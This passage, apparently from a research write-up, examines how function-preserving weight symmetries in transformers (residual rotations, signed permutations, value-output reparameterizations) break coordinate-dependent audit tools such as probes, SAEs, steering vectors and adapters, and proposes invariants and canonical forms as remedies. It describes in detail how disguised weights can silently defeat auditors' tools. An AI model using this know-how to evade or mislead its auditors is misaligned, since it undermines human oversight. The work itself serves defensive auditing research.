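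Rescaling works for ReLU neurons, as in the earlier toy network, but not for smooth functions such as SiLU, which many current models use. Doubling SiLU's input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from about 0.73 to about 1.76. Zhao and colleagues list a different symmetry for tanh. Flipping the sign of a tanh neuron's input flips the sign of its output, so reversing the signs of both its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

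Gated MLPs again allow some rescaling, because their nonlinear function σ acts only on the W_gate branch. Kim uses this to multiply a neuron's column of W_up by c and divide its row of W_down by c, leaving W_gate unchanged. Since the W_up branch is linear, c can be negative, which reverses the sign of the neuron's activation.

Mixing neurons is still impossible in a gated MLP. Bento and Seabra point out that the entry-by-entry product is an obstacle as well as the elementwise σ, because rotating two vectors and then multiplying them gives a different result from multiplying first and then rotating. They wanted to rotate these neurons for quantization but could merge only half of the operation into the weights. The other half runs as an extra multiplication, which adds 3.2 to 5.1% to the MLP's running time. An auditor can find that multiplication in the model's code, whereas a rotation between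 W_V and W_O needs no extra code.

### The residual stream

Every layer uses the residual stream, so changing the stream's coordinates means changing every layer. Replacing each residual vector h with h·G, where G is an invertible matrix, requires multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream (the token embedding, W_O and W_down) by G on the right, along with any biases that write to it. Every matrix that reads from the stream (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_gate, W_up and the final matrix that produces the logits) must be multiplied by G⁻¹ on the left. The queries, keys, values, MLP neuron activations and logits then stay the same.

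Without normalization, G could be any invertible matrix. RMSNorm divides each vector by its root mean square, so it rules out any G that stretches some directions more than others. That leaves orthogonal matrices, which are rotations and reflections.

The next obstacle is the gains. Multiplying each coordinate by its gain multiplies the vector by a diagonal matrix D. One solution is to absorb D into the matrices applied to the normalized vector, replacing each such matrix W with D·W and setting the gains to 1. Any rotation then leaves the output unchanged, and compression methods such as QuaRot rely on this.

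If the gains stay explicit, the rotated model needs Gᵀ·D·G in place of D, but a list of gains can only store a diagonal matrix. For example, in a stream with two coordinates and gains of 1 and 2, a 45-degree rotation turns D into [[1.5,0.5],[0.5,1.5]], which is not diagonal.

In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that only signed permutations remain in this case. These reorder the coordinates and can flip the sign of any of them. The gains move with their coordinates but keep their signs. The proof relies on Gᵀ·D·G being diagonal for every normalization layer in the model. If no two coordinates have the same gains in all of those layers, G must send each coordinate axis to a coordinate axis. In five public checkpoints, Sweeney found up to 345 coordinates with tied gains in a single layer, but no pair tied in every layer.

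This theorem limits only the changes a person can make while leaving the gains in place. Multiplying one gain by t and dividing the matching row of every reading matrix by t also leaves the output unchanged, so ordinary-looking gains do not prove that the stream still has its original coordinates. In models that use the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, only the logit computation comes after the final gain, so absorbing that gain requires storing two separate matrices.

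LayerNorm is more restrictive because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates. The vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and becomes (1, −1). Flipping the sign of its second coordinate gives (3, −1), which has mean 1 and becomes (2, −2), whereas a symmetry would require (1, 1). Reordering the coordinates preserves the mean, and flipping every sign flips the sign of the mean. With explicit gains, Sweeney finds that LayerNorm allows only permutations and one global sign flip, which must also flip the signs of LayerNorm's own biases.

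Here too, which rotations work depends on what the person changing the weights leaves in place. If they keep LayerNorm but absorb its gains, any rotation that keeps the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed works. This is the special direction in Karasan's definition. Theus and colleagues also rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm. Subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication, so they absorb it into the matrices that write to the stream, and then any rotation works. An auditor can see from the converted model's architecture that it no longer uses LayerNorm.

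### Counting the freedom

Llama 3.3 70B, the base model of the main introspection adapter, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head dimension of 128. The value-output freedom alone has 80 × 8 × 128² dimensions, or about 10.5 million. The table also lists the other continuous symmetries, whose dimensions are calculated from the model's 28,672 MLP neurons per layer and 8,192 residual coordinates.

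| Change | Free numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix between values and outputs | 128² per key-value head | 10,485,760 |
| Rotation and rescaling of rotary planes in queries and keys | 128 per key-value head | 81,920 |
| Rescaling between W_up and W_down | 1 per neuron | 2,293,760 |
| Trading gains with the matrices that follow | 8,192 in each of 161 normalization layers | 1,318,912 |
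| Rotation of the residual stream | 8,192 × 8,191 / 2 for the whole model | 33,550,336 |

These add up to nearly 48 million dimensions, less than 0.1% of the model's 70 billion parameters. Older designs have proportionally more. Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters, or about 1%. The share is larger because that model has neither rotary encoding nor shared key-value heads.

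One rotation of the residual stream can alter nearly every weight in the model, even though the percentage is small. The count is more useful as a measure of how much an auditor would have to work out to reverse the change, which is a single 8,192×8,192 rotation for the residual stream and 640 separate 128×128 matrices for values and outputs. The auditor would also have to work out any reorderings and sign flips, which the count leaves out because they are discrete and add no dimensions.

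### How exact the equality is on a computer

These changes leave the output identical in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Sweeney applied random relabelings of the residual stream to seven models in float32, the usual 32-bit number format, and compared the logits before and after. The largest difference was 0.000128, in Llama-2-7B-chat. An error of that size changes the odds between two possible next tokens by less than 0.03%.

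Changes that are invalid under the theorem had much larger effects. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, shifted a logit by as much as 105.8. In TinyLlama, relabeling the stream without also relabeling the biases added to it produced a difference of 10.1. An auditor could therefore easily tell a valid relabeling from a mistaken one by comparing the two models' logits.

Sweeney's float32 figures cover only relabelings of the residual stream, which cause the least rounding error. A signed permutation reorders the stored weights and flips some signs, so rounding errors arise only because the computer adds the same numbers in a different order. A general rotation produces new weights, which the computer has to round when it stores them. A nearly singular S causes larger errors still, because its inverse has very large entries that magnify them.

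There is some evidence that these other changes preserve the output too. Wang and Wang report that valid attention changes preserved the outputs of GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters to machine precision. Bento and Seabra's rotations left perplexity unchanged in a comparison that used BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. But perplexity is an average, so it can stay the same while individual logits change. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can alter which one the model picks, and the texts generated by the original and changed models can then diverge. To check that two files compute the same function, an auditor should compare their logits on the same fixed text, within a tolerance suited to the number format.

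## Finding which audit tools depend on the coordinates

Before trusting a tool, an auditor can apply one of the architecture's known symmetries to a copy of a model and compare the tool's readings on the original and the copy. Both compute the same function, so if the readings differ by more than the tool's ordinary random variation, the tool depends on the coordinates.

The test has four steps:

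1. Apply a randomly chosen symmetry to the copy and save the matrices that define it.
2. Confirm that the outputs have not changed. Karasan checked on ten prompts that the models chose the same tokens and that log-probabilities differed by less than 0.0001.
3. Run the tool on the copy in three ways: unchanged, transformed with the saved matrices, and re-fitted from scratch.
4. Run the tool a second time on the original, to see how much its readings vary anyway.

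The transformed tool should reproduce the original reading. If it doesn't, the auditor has probably transformed it wrongly. If the unchanged tool doesn't reproduce the original reading but the re-fitted one does, the auditor can keep using the tool as long as they fit it on the weights under audit. If the re-fitted tool's reading also differs from the original by more than the variation in step 4, the reading is not a property of the model's function.

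An audit tool's output can stay correct under one symmetry and become wrong under another. Rotating the residual stream does not change the activations of the MLP neurons, so a list of important MLP neurons stays correct, but reordering the neurons makes the list wrong. Sweeney points out that residual coordinates, MLP neurons and SAE features each have their own symmetries, so an auditor has to test a tool under each kind of symmetry separately.

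### Origins of the idea

The idea comes from work on input attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) required an attribution method to give identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function, and called this implementation invariance.

Gradients of the output with respect to the input meet the requirement, because the derivative of a function does not depend on how a network computes it. In the two-neuron network f, the gradient at x = 2 is 2·3 − 1 = 5. After swapping and rescaling the neurons, it is 0.2·30 − 1, which is also 5. Adding the pair of neurons that cancel each other out contributes 4 and −4, so the gradient stays the same. The rewritten network g also has a gradient of 5 at x = 2, although no symmetry connects it to f. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight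 line from a baseline input to the actual input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. They showed that two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, fail the requirement because they pass scores backwards through the layers by rules that depend on the intermediate activations.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, changed the coordinates of the input instead. They added the same constant to every input and adjusted the first layer's bias to cancel it, so the hidden activations and outputs stayed the same. Several attribution methods then gave different results.

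For example, in the one-input model f₁(x) = 3x, multiplying the gradient by the input gives an attribution of 6 at x = 2. If 10 is added to every input, the model f₂(x) = 3x − 30 keeps the outputs the same. The same example now has x = 12 and the output is still 6, but gradient times input gives 36. The plain gradient is 3 in both models. Integrated gradients gives 36 if the baseline stays at 0, and 6 if the baseline moves to 10 along with the data. Kindermans and colleagues likewise found that the reliability of integrated gradients depended on the choice of baseline.

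In 2026, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, proposed that symmetries should define interpretability itself. They argue that existing definitions are too informal for anyone to test, and suggest four conditions:

- A user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- The model keeps only the information in the input that the task needs.
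- The model's concepts mean the same to the model as to the user.
- The model has a form, such as linear, that the user can reason about.

None of these conditions covers changes to a model's weights. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) also defines its symmetries as transformations of a model's inputs. An auditor could therefore adopt either framework and still use a probe that fails after a rotation.

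Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that the proposal does not explain how breaking a symmetry makes an existing interpretability method fail. They also warn that favouring symmetries people find interpretable could lead researchers to overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour. The first objection is weaker for weight symmetries, because an auditor can apply the symmetry and watch the tool fail. The second still applies, because a tool can give the same reading in all coordinates and still miss such structure, as a detector that always answers "no" would.

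### Which tools recover when an auditor re-fits them

Suppose somebody changes an activation vector h to h·G, where G is any invertible matrix. A linear probe with weights w and bias b computes h·w + b. On the new activations, a probe with weights G⁻¹·w computes

(h·G)·(G⁻¹·w) + b = h·w + b

Every probe on the old activations therefore has a counterpart on the new ones with the same predictions and training loss. If the auditor fits the probe without a penalty on its weights, and the data determine a single best probe, that probe makes the same predictions before and after the change. Determining a single best probe usually takes more examples than coordinates. With 500 examples and 8,192 coordinates, many probes fit the training data perfectly but disagree on new inputs, and which one the software finds can depend on the coordinates.

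A ridge probe avoids this problem by adding a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss. The counterpart's penalty is λ‖G⁻¹·w‖², which equals the original for every w only if G preserves lengths. The guarantee therefore holds for rotations and reflections but not for general linear maps. For example, with λ = 1 and one training example with activation 1 and target 1, the probe minimizes (1 − w)² + w², so w and the prediction are both 0.5. If the activation is multiplied by 10, the probe minimizes (1 − 10w)² + w² and predicts about 0.99. In general, multiplying the activations by c has the same effect on the predictions as dividing λ by c².

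The same distinction applies to SAEs, which learn by minimizing the reconstruction error plus a penalty that limits how many features are active. After a rotation, rotating the encoder and decoder to match gives the same features and error, so the best possible SAE is equivalent to the best one before the rotation. A general linear map stretches some directions, and errors in those directions then count for more. Even after a rotation, an auditor should not expect a retrained SAE to recover every feature, because Paulo and Belrose, cited by Sweeney, found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

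These results are good news for tools in the residual stream, because with RMSNorm the only changes of coordinates there are rotations, reflections and multiplication of the whole stream by one positive constant, which the normalization divides out. The constant must be the same in every layer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that varying it between layers would require an extra multiplication on the path that carries the stream past each block, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have. An auditor can remove the constant by rescaling the activations to a fixed average length before fitting. A re-fitted ridge probe then makes the same predictions as before the change, and training an SAE is an equivalent problem. In a LayerNorm model, the auditor should also subtract the mean from each vector, because anything written along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) has no effect on the model's output.

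Value vectors are less safe to audit, since any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between W_V and W_O without changing the head's output. A ridge probe or SAE fitted on the value vectors can give a different reading after such a change, even if the auditor re-fits it. The simplest remedy is to fit the tool on what the head adds to the residual stream, which is computed after W_O and so stays the same. Another is to whiten the value vectors first, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. Two whitened versions of the same activations differ only by a rotation or reflection, which re-fitting a ridge probe or SAE can compensate for. But whitening also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise.

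Some re-fitted tools depend on the coordinates even in the residual stream, because they treat each coordinate separately. One example is a probe whose penalty favours using few coordinates. Another is a ridge probe fitted after standardizing each coordinate, a common preprocessing step. Rotating the activations before standardizing them gives a different result from rotating them afterwards.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* considers families of probes that consist of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions. It shows that the only such families safe under any invertible linear map plus a shift are the families of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case. A probe restricted to a few products of coordinates is not safe. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns x₁·x₂ into (u² − v²)/2, where u and v are the new coordinates, so a probe allowed only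 one product could read a property encoded as x₁·x₂ before the rotation but not after it.

### Sorting the tools

Similar algebra applies to most of the other tools. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to a residual vector from an earlier layer, to see which tokens that vector already makes likely. Rotating the residual stream also changes the output matrix, and the two changes cancel as long as the auditor uses the output matrix of the model under audit, not the reference model's.

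Head-level patching has the same effect before and after a function-preserving change, though the head's number may change, because the patched activation comes from a run of the same model and is therefore in the same coordinates. The effect of patching a single residual coordinate can change after a rotation, because coordinate 5, for example, then contains a mixture of the old coordinates.

In a language model, gradient-based input attribution uses token embeddings, which are written in the coordinates of the residual stream. A common score for a token is the dot product of its embedding h and the gradient g. If h becomes h·G, the gradient becomes G⁻¹·g, so the dot product stays the same. The length of the gradient, another common score, stays the same if G is a rotation, but not for a general invertible G.

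A steering vector built from the average difference between two sets of activations changes with the coordinates. If every activation h becomes h·G, the average difference v becomes v·G, so a re-fitted steering vector has the same effect as the original. The old vector v points in the wrong direction if it is reused without re-fitting. If v is spread evenly over d coordinates and G is a random signed permutation, the cosine between v and v·G is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, or roughly 0.02 for 2,048 coordinates.

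Similarity measures compare the activations of two models on the same inputs. One of the most widely used is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of X and Y be the two models' activations, with the average of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is then

‖Xᵀ·Y‖² / (‖Xᵀ·X‖·‖Yᵀ·Y‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating Y changes none of these norms, and multiplying Y by c multiplies the numerator and the denominator by c². CKA is therefore safe in the residual stream, but a general linear map can change it.

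The table sorts the tools by how they behave under the symmetries that affect them.

| Tool | Carried over unchanged | Re-fitted on the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens with the audited model's own output matrix | Unaffected | Nothing to fit |
| Patching a whole head's output | Unaffected, though head numbers can change | Nothing to fit |
| Dot product of embedding and gradient, one score per token | Unaffected | Nothing to fit |
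| CKA | Unaffected by rotation and overall scaling | Nothing to fit |
| Linear probe without a penalty | Broken | Same predictions after any invertible change |
| Ridge probe | Broken | Same predictions after a rotation |
| SAE | Broken | Equivalent training problem after a rotation |
| Steering vector from a difference of averages | Broken | Same effect after any invertible change |
| List of MLP neurons | Broken by reordering | Same neurons under new numbers |
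| List of residual coordinates | Broken | Same coordinates under new numbers after a signed permutation, no counterpart after a general rotation |
| Tool that standardizes each coordinate | Broken | Can still change after a rotation |
| Model that takes weights as its input | Broken unless its design removes the symmetry | Partly restored by training on transformed copies |

### Tests of coordinate lists and adapters

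Sweeney tested several published ways of naming important coordinates. For one of them, Sweeney scored each residual coordinate in four language models by multiplying its activation by its gradient, then listed the top ten. After a random signed permutation of the residual stream, the logits differed by about 0.00002 at most, but the old and new lists had no coordinates in common. Translating the new list back with the known permutation restored all ten original coordinates. The sign flips did not affect the scores, because they reverse the sign of both the activation and the gradient, leaving the product unchanged.

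Sweeney found the same pattern with steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal in TinyLlama, a small open model. The transformed vectors steered the model as the originals had, to within 0.00003. But the ten largest coordinates of the old and new vectors overlapped by at most 0.05 out of 10 on average. Two random sets of ten out of 2,048 coordinates would overlap by about 0.05 on average.

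These results depend on the change being a signed permutation, which matches each old coordinate to exactly one new coordinate. A general rotation mixes the coordinates, so there is no such matching to recover. In *Secret Coordinates*, Choi asks whether a developer can publish a model in secret coordinates so that outsiders cannot edit it easily. Suppose that a useful edit to a two-layer linear model rescales each hidden coordinate by its own amount, and that these amounts sum to zero. After a random rotation, the best edit that still rescales coordinates one at a time captures on average only 2/(d + 2) of the original edit's squared size, where d is the number of coordinates.

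The same calculation applies to an audit tool that gives each coordinate its own importance score. Put the scores s₁ to s_d on the diagonal of a matrix D. A rotation R turns D into R·D·Rᵀ, whose i-th diagonal entry is the sum of R_ij²·s_j over all j. For a random rotation, R_ij⁴ averages 3/(d(d + 2)), and R_ij²·R_ik² averages 1/(d(d + 2)) when j and k differ. Because the scores sum to zero, the products s_j·s_k over all pairs with j ≠ k add up to minus the sum of the squared scores. The average squared diagonal entry is therefore

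(3 − 1)/(d(d + 2)) × (sum of squared scores)

There are d such entries, so together they keep 2/(d + 2) of the original total, which is half with two coordinates and about 0.05% with 4,096.

If the scores do not sum to zero, their average survives any rotation, but it does not distinguish one coordinate from another. The rest of the information moves off the diagonal, where a tool that scores one coordinate at a time cannot detect it. Choi writes that secret coordinates "break locality, not rank". A re-fitted probe can still find a direction after the rotation because it can combine any number of coordinates. MLP neurons avoid most of this loss because rotating them changes the model's output.

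The closest test for tools that consist of weights is Sweeney's transfer of a LoRA adapter trained to make Qwen2.5-1.5B classify film reviews as positive or negative. Sweeney applied a random signed permutation to the base model and added the adapter in three ways.

| Adapter | Accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy on TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| On the original model | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| No adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
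| Carried over unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Transformed by reordering only | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Transformed by reordering and signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |

The correct transformation recovered almost all of the adapter's accuracy, so the adapter itself was not damaged. On Qwen, correcting the order but not the signs made it useless. The carried-over adapter kept 23% of its benefit on Qwen, so an auditor cannot assume that a broken tool will produce obvious nonsense. The drop that Merrill and Medley found with an introspection adapter, which is also a LoRA adapter, is consistent with this result.

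### Tests of models that read weights

In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that take a network's weights as input. Each network was a neural field, which stores a single image by mapping positions to colours. The classifier had to identify what the image shows from the field's weights.

One symmetry of these fields comes from their sine functions, which repeat, so adding a whole period to a neuron's bias doesn't change the image. Cha and colleagues applied such shifts to 10,000 test fields and gave the shifted fields to HiddenProbe, a published reader that uses the fields' hidden activations. A shift of one period changed 7.3% of its predictions but lowered its accuracy only from 57.8% to 57.6%. A shift of three periods changed 22.0% of predictions and lowered accuracy to 54.4%. ProbeGen, a reader that uses only the fields'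 outputs, had an accuracy of 57.3%, and none of its predictions changed.

Flipping signs changed 10.5% of HiddenProbe's predictions but raised its accuracy only slightly, because some predictions became wrong while others became right. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of these changes, so an auditor who runs the test should count how many individual readings change.

Other readers did much worse. When Cha and colleagues reordered and rescaled the neurons in simple fields that each stored one of six shapes, the accuracy of a reader based on weight statistics fell from 96.7% to 24.2%. Normalizing each neuron's scale before computing the statistics kept accuracy at 97.5%. Training on randomly transformed copies helped less reliably. For one reader of handwritten digits, it raised accuracy on transformed fields from 20.0% to 55.5%, but the transformations still changed 38% of its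 predictions.

Cha and colleagues also gave the shape fields' weights to two language models, Astra and Sol, as lists of numbers. Reordering and rescaling the weights lowered Astra's accuracy from 88.3% to 81.1% and Sol's from 86.7% to 79.4%. But 13.3% of Astra's repeated answers and 16.7% of Sol's disagreed even when the weights stayed the same. A test on the full pattern of answers could not rule out chance for either model (p = 0.162). With only 60 fields and three answers per version, the experiment was too small to show whether the changes to the weights caused the drops in accuracy.

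These fields are tiny compared with a language model, so the percentages do not predict how well a weight reader would perform in a real audit. They do show that good accuracy on unmodified weights is weak evidence that a reader will perform well on equivalent ones.

### A re-fitted measurement that still changes

Karasan found that one measurement depends on the coordinates even though an auditor computes it afresh on each set of activations. The measurement estimates whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence a model needs to answer a question. It selects the main directions in which the passage's activations vary, then computes how much of the answer's activations lie along them.

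The problem comes from parallel analysis, the method the tool uses to decide how many directions to keep. Parallel analysis shuffles each coordinate's values across tokens, separately from the other coordinates, and keeps the leading directions that have more variance than the shuffled data would. Suppose all the variance lies along one direction. If that direction coincides with coordinate 1, shuffling leaves its variance unchanged, so the real data have no more variance than the shuffled data and the method keeps nothing. If a rotation has spread the direction over several coordinates, the activations have the same geometry, but shuffling removes the correlations between those coordinates, and the method keeps one direction.

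Karasan tested this on five small language models and three sets of questions, with five random rotations per model. In the median comparison, rotation changed the number of directions for 79% of passages and the final yes-or-no decision for 26%. The number typically changed by only 2 out of about 39. Repeating the shuffle with different random numbers, without rotation, changed none of 1,200 decisions.

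The pipeline also standardizes each coordinate, which could have caused the instability, so Karasan repeated the test without that step. The real data then varied by exactly the same amounts before and after rotation, but the number of directions still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages.

The 26% figure partly reflects the decision threshold, which Karasan set on the original model and carried over to the rotated one. Scores can also be compared without a threshold, by checking whether the passage with the evidence scores higher than the one without it. In the median case, rotation reversed that order for 10% of questions. Re-fitting the threshold would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

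Replacing the measurement would remove the dependence on the coordinates, apparently without making the two kinds of passage harder to tell apart. Karasan built two scores from the lengths of activation vectors and the dot products between them, which rotations preserve. Rotation changed these scores by less than 0.0000001. Their median AUROCs were 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for the original score.

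### Different steering vectors with the same effect

Comparing the directions of steering vectors fitted on two checkpoints is an unreliable way to detect a change of coordinates, because very different vectors can have nearly the same effect within a single model.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a small steering vector v changes the logits by approximately J·v, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. If J·u is zero for some nonzero direction u, then adding any multiple of u to v leaves this approximate effect unchanged. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show which of these infinitely many vectors represents the concept. However, J is different for every prompt, which weakens the argument because a direction that has no effect on one prompt may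 matter on another.

They also tested the claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular unit vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a negligible effect. They then compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. The cosines between the vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

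The cosine of −0.54 is hard to interpret. The two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions but produced similar scores, perhaps only because neither had much effect. Still, the results are a reason to compare steering vectors by their effects on the model's outputs. A low cosine between vectors from two checkpoints does not show that anyone changed the coordinates.

### A GPT-2 study that changed the training instead

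*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) might seem to test circuit analysis under changed coordinates directly. It compares the standard GPT-2 small with a version whose tokenizer numbers the tokens in random order. Both models had to supply the recipient's name in incomplete sentences such as "John and Mary went shopping, and John gave a bag to", where the right answer is "Mary".

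Florencio and Barton report that the same attention heads accounted for most of the result in both models. Patching showed that information took a similar route in both, from the second mention of the subject to the end of the sentence. But in the modified model, the signal was more diffuse and the last layers continued to change the result.

But they trained the modified model from scratch on the permuted tokens, using a different dataset from the original GPT-2's. The two models' weights therefore differ for reasons unrelated to a symmetry, so the study does not test an exact reparameterization. The more diffuse signal may come from the new training run. The agreement on individual heads is also surprising, because the order of heads is arbitrary and there is no reason for heads with the same number to have the same function in separately trained models.

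An exact version of the experiment would take the trained GPT-2, renumber its tokens and reorder the rows of its embedding matrix to match. Each token would keep its embedding, so every activation inside the model and every patching result would stay the same.

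## Undoing a symmetry before reading the model

Re-fitting a tool is the simplest response to a change of coordinates, but it can take too much work. An introspection adapter takes hundreds of fine-tunes to build, and a list of important neurons may come from a study that nobody wants to repeat. An auditor who wants to keep using such a tool can instead handle the change of coordinates in one of three ways. The choice depends mostly on what the auditor wants to learn and whether a trusted related model exists.

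| Remedy | When to choose it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Read only invariant quantities | The question is about sizes, similarities or a model's origin | The weights under audit |
| Bring the weights to a canonical form | Two files may contain the same model, or no reference model exists | The weights and an agreed convention |
| Match the weights to a reference model | The auditor wants to reuse a tool fitted on an earlier or public model | A trusted related checkpoint |

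### Reading quantities that no symmetry changes

An attention head's value and output matrices affect the model only through their product M = W_V·W_O. Without rotary encoding, the query and key matrices likewise matter only through W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Kim notes that circuit-level descriptions of attention already use these two products, so these descriptions stay the same under any change of coordinates inside the head.

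For activations, François and Ravera (2026) suggest using the matrix X·Xᵀ, which contains the dot product of every pair of token vectors. Rotating the residual stream by G leaves this matrix unchanged, because (X·G)·(X·G)ᵀ = X·Xᵀ. Their paper, *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, has no experiments, but Karasan's two replacement scores relied on the same fact.

The product M is not fully invariant. If somebody rotates the residual stream by G, M becomes Gᵀ·M·G, so its entries change. Its singular values do not. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as

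M = U·Σ·Vᵀ

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the columns of V. Σ is diagonal, and its entries, the singular values, are non-negative and in descending order. For a value-output product, the columns of U are the directions the head reads, the columns of V are the directions it writes, and the singular values say how strongly it connects each pair.

Model fingerprinting researchers use such invariants to show that one model derives from another, even if somebody has disguised the weights. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, use the singular values of W_Q·W_Kᵀ and the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ·W_K, and prove that both stay the same under a reordering of the residual coordinates or an invertible change of the query and key coordinates. The proof also covers rotations of the residual stream, since the only property of a reordering it uses is that its transpose is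 its inverse. An auditor should absorb the normalization gains into the matrices before computing such a fingerprint, because moving scale between a gain and the matrices that follow it changes the raw product.

Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint only a little. Weyl's inequality, which Zhang and colleagues cite, limits the change in each singular value to at most the largest singular value of the change to the matrix. In their tests on model families including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B, the fingerprint still identified related models after fine-tuning, pruning and quantization.

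An auditor can therefore use a fingerprint to choose a public model as the reference for a stranger's checkpoint. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) computes a p-value for the hypothesis that two models started training from independent random weights. Among the 210 pairs formed from 21 open-weight models, its tests correctly identified every related pair. These tests make assumptions about how the models were trained. A separate test, which matches hidden activations, remains valid when somebody has deliberately transformed the weights.

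A measurement can be invariant to a symmetry and still be uninformative. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined CKA, a similarity measure that rotations leave unchanged. With 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, two sets of unrelated random numbers scored 0.976, close to the maximum of 1. Correcting a known bias in the estimate lowered this to 0.001. Even with the correction, seven language models with no common ancestor scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. One small Qwen3 model scored higher against an unrelated Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than against its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

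Tang and colleagues instead propose comparing models by a fingerprint of how their activations change from layer to layer, which does not depend on the order of the coordinates. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of neurons that tend to be active together, which works even for models of different widths. Reordering neurons does not affect which ones are active together, but a general rotation mixes the neurons, so the same argument does not apply to rotations.

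Invariants also leave out much of what an auditor wants to know. A head's singular values do not identify the directions it reads from or writes to, so they cannot show what the head does.

### Computing a canonical form

A canonical form keeps that information. The auditor takes the SVD of M and divides the singular values evenly between the two factors:

W_V* = U·Σ^½ and W_O* = Σ^½·Vᵀ

Here Σ^½ contains the square roots of the singular values. The product of the factors is U·Σ·Vᵀ = M, so the head computes the same function as before. For a query-key pair without rotary encoding, M is W_Q·W_Kᵀ and the factors are W_Q* = U·Σ^½ and W_K* = V·Σ^½. If somebody has inserted S and S⁻¹ between the original matrices, they cancel in M and cannot affect the factors the auditor computes from it.

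For example, the two-dimensional head from the list of symmetries has the same product, M = [[1,1],[0,2]], before and after the 90-degree rotation of its value vectors.

The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of Mᵀ·M = [[1,1],[1,5]]. These eigenvalues solve λ² − 6λ + 4 = 0, so they are 3 + √5 and 3 − √5, and the singular values are about 2.288 and 0.874. The eigenvectors are the columns of V, and M·V·Σ⁻¹ gives U:

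U ≈ [[0.526, 0.851],[0.851, −0.526]] and V ≈ [[0.230, 0.973],[0.973, −0.230]]

Multiplying by the square roots of the singular values, about 1.513 and 0.935, gives

W_V* ≈ [[0.795, 0.795],[1.287, −0.492]] and W_O* ≈ [[0.348, 1.472],[0.910, −0.215]]

For the token (1, 1), the value vector was (1, 2) in the original head and (2, −1) in the rotated one. In canonical form it is about (2.082, 0.304) in both heads, and both still add (1, 3) to the residual stream. A probe fitted on canonical value vectors therefore works on either version.

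In Llama 3.3 70B, M has 8,192 rows and columns, but the auditor doesn't need to compute it in full. QR decompositions give W_V = Q₁·R₁ and W_Oᵀ = Q₂·R₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ have perpendicular unit columns. Then M = Q₁·(R₁·R₂ᵀ)·Q₂ᵀ, so the auditor only needs the SVD of the 128×128 matrix R₁·R₂ᵀ. If several query heads share one value matrix, the auditor joins their output matrices side by side into one matrix, because the same S⁻¹ multiplies each output matrix.

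Rotating the residual stream also leaves canonical value vectors unchanged, provided that the auditor has absorbed the gains first. The rotation changes a normalized residual vector h to h·G and U to Gᵀ·U, and G cancels in their product. A probe on these vectors can therefore keep working after both kinds of change without a reference model.

Similar conventions work for other parts of the model. For the residual stream, the auditor can use the right singular vectors of the token embedding matrix as the new axes. In a gated MLP, the auditor can rescale each neuron so that its column of W_up and its row of W_down have the same length, then sort the neurons by the length of their columns in W_gate.

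François and Ravera give the same factorization for values and outputs and point out that it isn't the only choice. One could equally put all the singular values into one factor. The auditor only has to use the same convention every time.

### What a canonical form leaves open

Flipping the signs of a column of U and the matching column of V leaves M unchanged, so each coordinate of a canonical value vector can have either sign. A head of dimension 128 has 2¹²⁸ possible sign combinations. The auditor can choose each sign so that the coordinate's average over a fixed text is positive. If the average is close to zero, rounding error may determine the sign.

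If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two corresponding directions gives another valid SVD. If they are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate the singular vectors a lot. The matrix [[1.01, 0],[0, 0.99]] has its singular vectors along the axes. Changing both zeros to 0.01 turns them by 22.5 degrees, although the singular values move only to about 1.014 and 0.986. Weyl's inequality limits how much the singular values can change, but it doesn't limit how far the singular vectors can turn.

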